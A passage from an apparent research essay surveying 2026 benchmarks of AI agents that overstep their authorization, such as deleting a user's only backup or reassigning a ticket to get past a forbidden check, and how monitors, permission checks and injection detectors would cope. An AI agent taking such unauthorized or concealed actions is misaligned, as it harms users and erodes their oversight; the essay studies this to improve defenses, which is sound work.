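Agents also take unauthorized actions when nobody is attacking them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this scope creep in about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios, using four coding agents and six models. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files and an old backup. Three of the four agents deleted the backup, which was the only copy of the login details for a live system.

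A separate test used 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt. One version stated what the user had authorized, and the other omitted that statement. With the GLM-4.6 model in Claude Code, removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorized action from 0.0% to 17.1% (13 of 76). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%.

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the prompt style, files and distractions also varied. There, GLM-4.6 overstepped only 2.6 percentage points more often when nothing stated the limits than when the prompt did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues accept that the 76 scenarios give an upper bound on the effect. Results on those 76 scenarios also varied between runs, with a third model overstepping 21.1% of the time in one set of runs without the passage and 6.6% in another.

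The program around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Qu and colleagues had turned off Claude Code's permission checks, so its figure doesn't describe the product with those checks on. In a sample of 50 runs, the automatic judge flagged all 19 that human reviewers considered overeager and 6 that they did not.

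### One run in five

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on how often current agents overstep. It collects 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its user's instructions and expands them into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Each task lists what counts as finishing it and which actions the user didn't authorize. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, but doesn't authorize it to post there.

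The experiment covered four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an action listed as unauthorized in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one configuration of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference overall.

Of the 1,315 runs with an unauthorized action, 1,209 (92%) also completed the user's task, so a detector that looks for an abandoned task would miss most of them.

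The 19.2% rate includes attacks, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain planted instructions or forged approvals. But attacks don't explain most of the overstepping. Zhang and colleagues built 87 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair shared a user request and an unauthorized action. One task contained a malicious injection, and the other contained an ordinary pressure, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the one the user had asked about. Agents took the unauthorized action in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% of runs with the ordinary pressure. If the 17.6% rate holds for all 118 tasks with attacks, the rate for the other 168 is about 20%.

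Models may have learned to distrust text that looks like an injection while remaining susceptible to ordinary cues, which would fit the idea that training teaches them to recognize how attacks look. But the ordinary pressures may also have been stronger. The pairs include no version without either pressure, so they don't show how many agents would have taken the action anyway.

If an attacker extends a task by requesting something that agents already tend to do unprompted, the attack success rate includes runs that the injection didn't cause. Hossen's study ruled this out by including runs with harmless notes. The Task Alignment Benchmark plants harmless but unneeded requests, so its tests fall between an attack and ordinary scope creep.

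### When the only way to finish is forbidden

Agents may also break limits the user has stated clearly. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can complete only by doing something its instructions forbid. In one, the agent has to check whether an ordinary help-desk account can read a restricted ticket, without changing who owns any ticket. The account can't read the ticket, but the agent can get the information by assigning the ticket to itself. The correct response is to stop and report that the permitted check failed.

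Eight models broke the limits in 13% to 66% of their runs. Caldwell and colleagues call these rates an upper bound for ordinary work, where an agent usually has some permitted way to finish. The judge that assessed most of the runs also flagged too many violations. A human expert audited 50 of the violations it reported and confirmed 36. Stating the limits in a formal document instead of a casual message made no significant difference across the models.

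In 46 runs, the agent obtained the secret through a forbidden action but never submitted it. A user who saw only the result would think the agent had respected the limits.

The coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested did stay within stated limits, so such limits seem to help most when the agent can finish within them. The three benchmarks differ on both points:

| Benchmark | Are the limits stated? | Can the agent finish within them? | Runs with an unauthorized action |
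|---|---|---|---|
| *Overeager Coding Agents* | In some scenarios | Yes | 0.2–27.7% |
| *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* | Mostly left to inference | Yes | 10.5–26.6% |
| *ScopeBench* | Yes | No | 13–66% |

The ranges cover different models and agent programs, and none of them is a rate for everyday use.

### What a monitor would flag

Scope creep makes it hard to use unauthorized actions as a sign of attack. Suppose a company runs an agent 100,000 times, and 10 of those runs contain a successful task extension. That attack rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real one. Suppose also that agents overstep unprompted in 19% of the other runs, a benchmark figure from Zhang and colleagues. A perfect monitor that flags every run with an unauthorized action, and nothing else, would flag

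10 + 0.19 × 99,990 ≈ 19,008 runs.

Only 10 of the monitor's 19,008 alerts, or about 1 in 1,900, would be attacks. The other 18,998 would also be correct, because the agent did exceed its authority, but anyone looking for attackers would have to search through them all.

The 19% is probably too high for ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues derived their tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped and deliberately left the unauthorized actions possible. The table shows how the result changes with other rates. The 0.2% is the lowest rate that Qu and colleagues measured for any combination of agent and model. The 1% and both attack rates are assumptions.

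| Attacks per 100,000 runs | Unprompted overstepping | Runs flagged | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 19,008 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1% | 1,010 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 210 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 19,810 | 5% |

Even with very little scope creep, or with a hundred times as many attacks, about 95% of the flagged runs would have no attacker.

A text detector could narrow the search, but it would also miss some of the attacks. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 18,998 runs without an attack, about 190 of them would remain. At the 69% miss rate that Biswas measured for the larger Prompt Guard 2 on harmlessly worded injections, it would catch about 3 of the 10 extensions, leaving roughly 193 runs to search. This estimate is optimistic, because the text that leads an agent to overstep may often look like an instruction, so the detector could wrongly flag more than 1% of the runs without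 an attack.

### Does the cause matter?

A system that blocks all unauthorized actions may not need to determine why the agent proposed them. An engineering post by Anthropic about its coding agent distinguishes overeager behavior, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, but concludes that the defense in all four cases is to block the action. Anthropic tuned its classifier to the first two because it had examples of them from internal testing.

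The same post defines prompt injection as redirecting the agent from the user's task toward the attacker's, which leaves out injections that extend the user's task. This omission doesn't affect a check that evaluates only the action, such as an authority envelope. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, likewise argues that a successful injection achieves nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action "regardless of intent".

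From this point of view, a monitor that flags 19,000 runs is working as intended, since users presumably don't want their only backup deleted, whether or not an attacker is involved. But developers have rarely tested access controls this way. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found that none of those on access control addressed harmless but out-of-scope behavior. Yang and colleagues did test permission checkers this way, in work that Rashidi doesn't discuss.

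Whether the agent was overeager or under attack matters more after an action is blocked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer way to proceed or asking the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. That is reasonable if the agent was merely overeager. In an attack, however, the agent may keep trying, as it did in Hossen's tests, until the decision passes to a user who can judge only from the agent's summary.

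Frequent blocks also make the user's approval less reliable. The programmer Simon Willison considers confirmation fatigue a real problem and doubts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps will keep an agent safe. If about a fifth of runs produced a request for approval, a user would see thousands of harmless requests for each attack.

Asking the user early enough may still help. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the unauthorized actions, and agents often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it first contacted the user after the unauthorized action.

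Willison also distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection and worries more about injection. One reason to agree is that an accident gets past a check only by chance, while an attacker can look for actions the check allows. A check that stops 95% of accidental oversteps could stop far fewer attacks once attackers know which actions it misses.

Blocking an action leaves the planted text in place. If a website is selling fake license keys, somebody still has to report the site and find out which other agents have read it. Grouping the flagged runs by source might help. Ordinary scope creep should be spread across many documents, while an attack might appear as several runs that read the same page and then tried to pay the same account. None of these studies tested this method, and it would miss an attack aimed at a single user. It would also miss the imitation of DeBank and the sixth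 quiz question, because neither led to a separate action that a monitor could flag.
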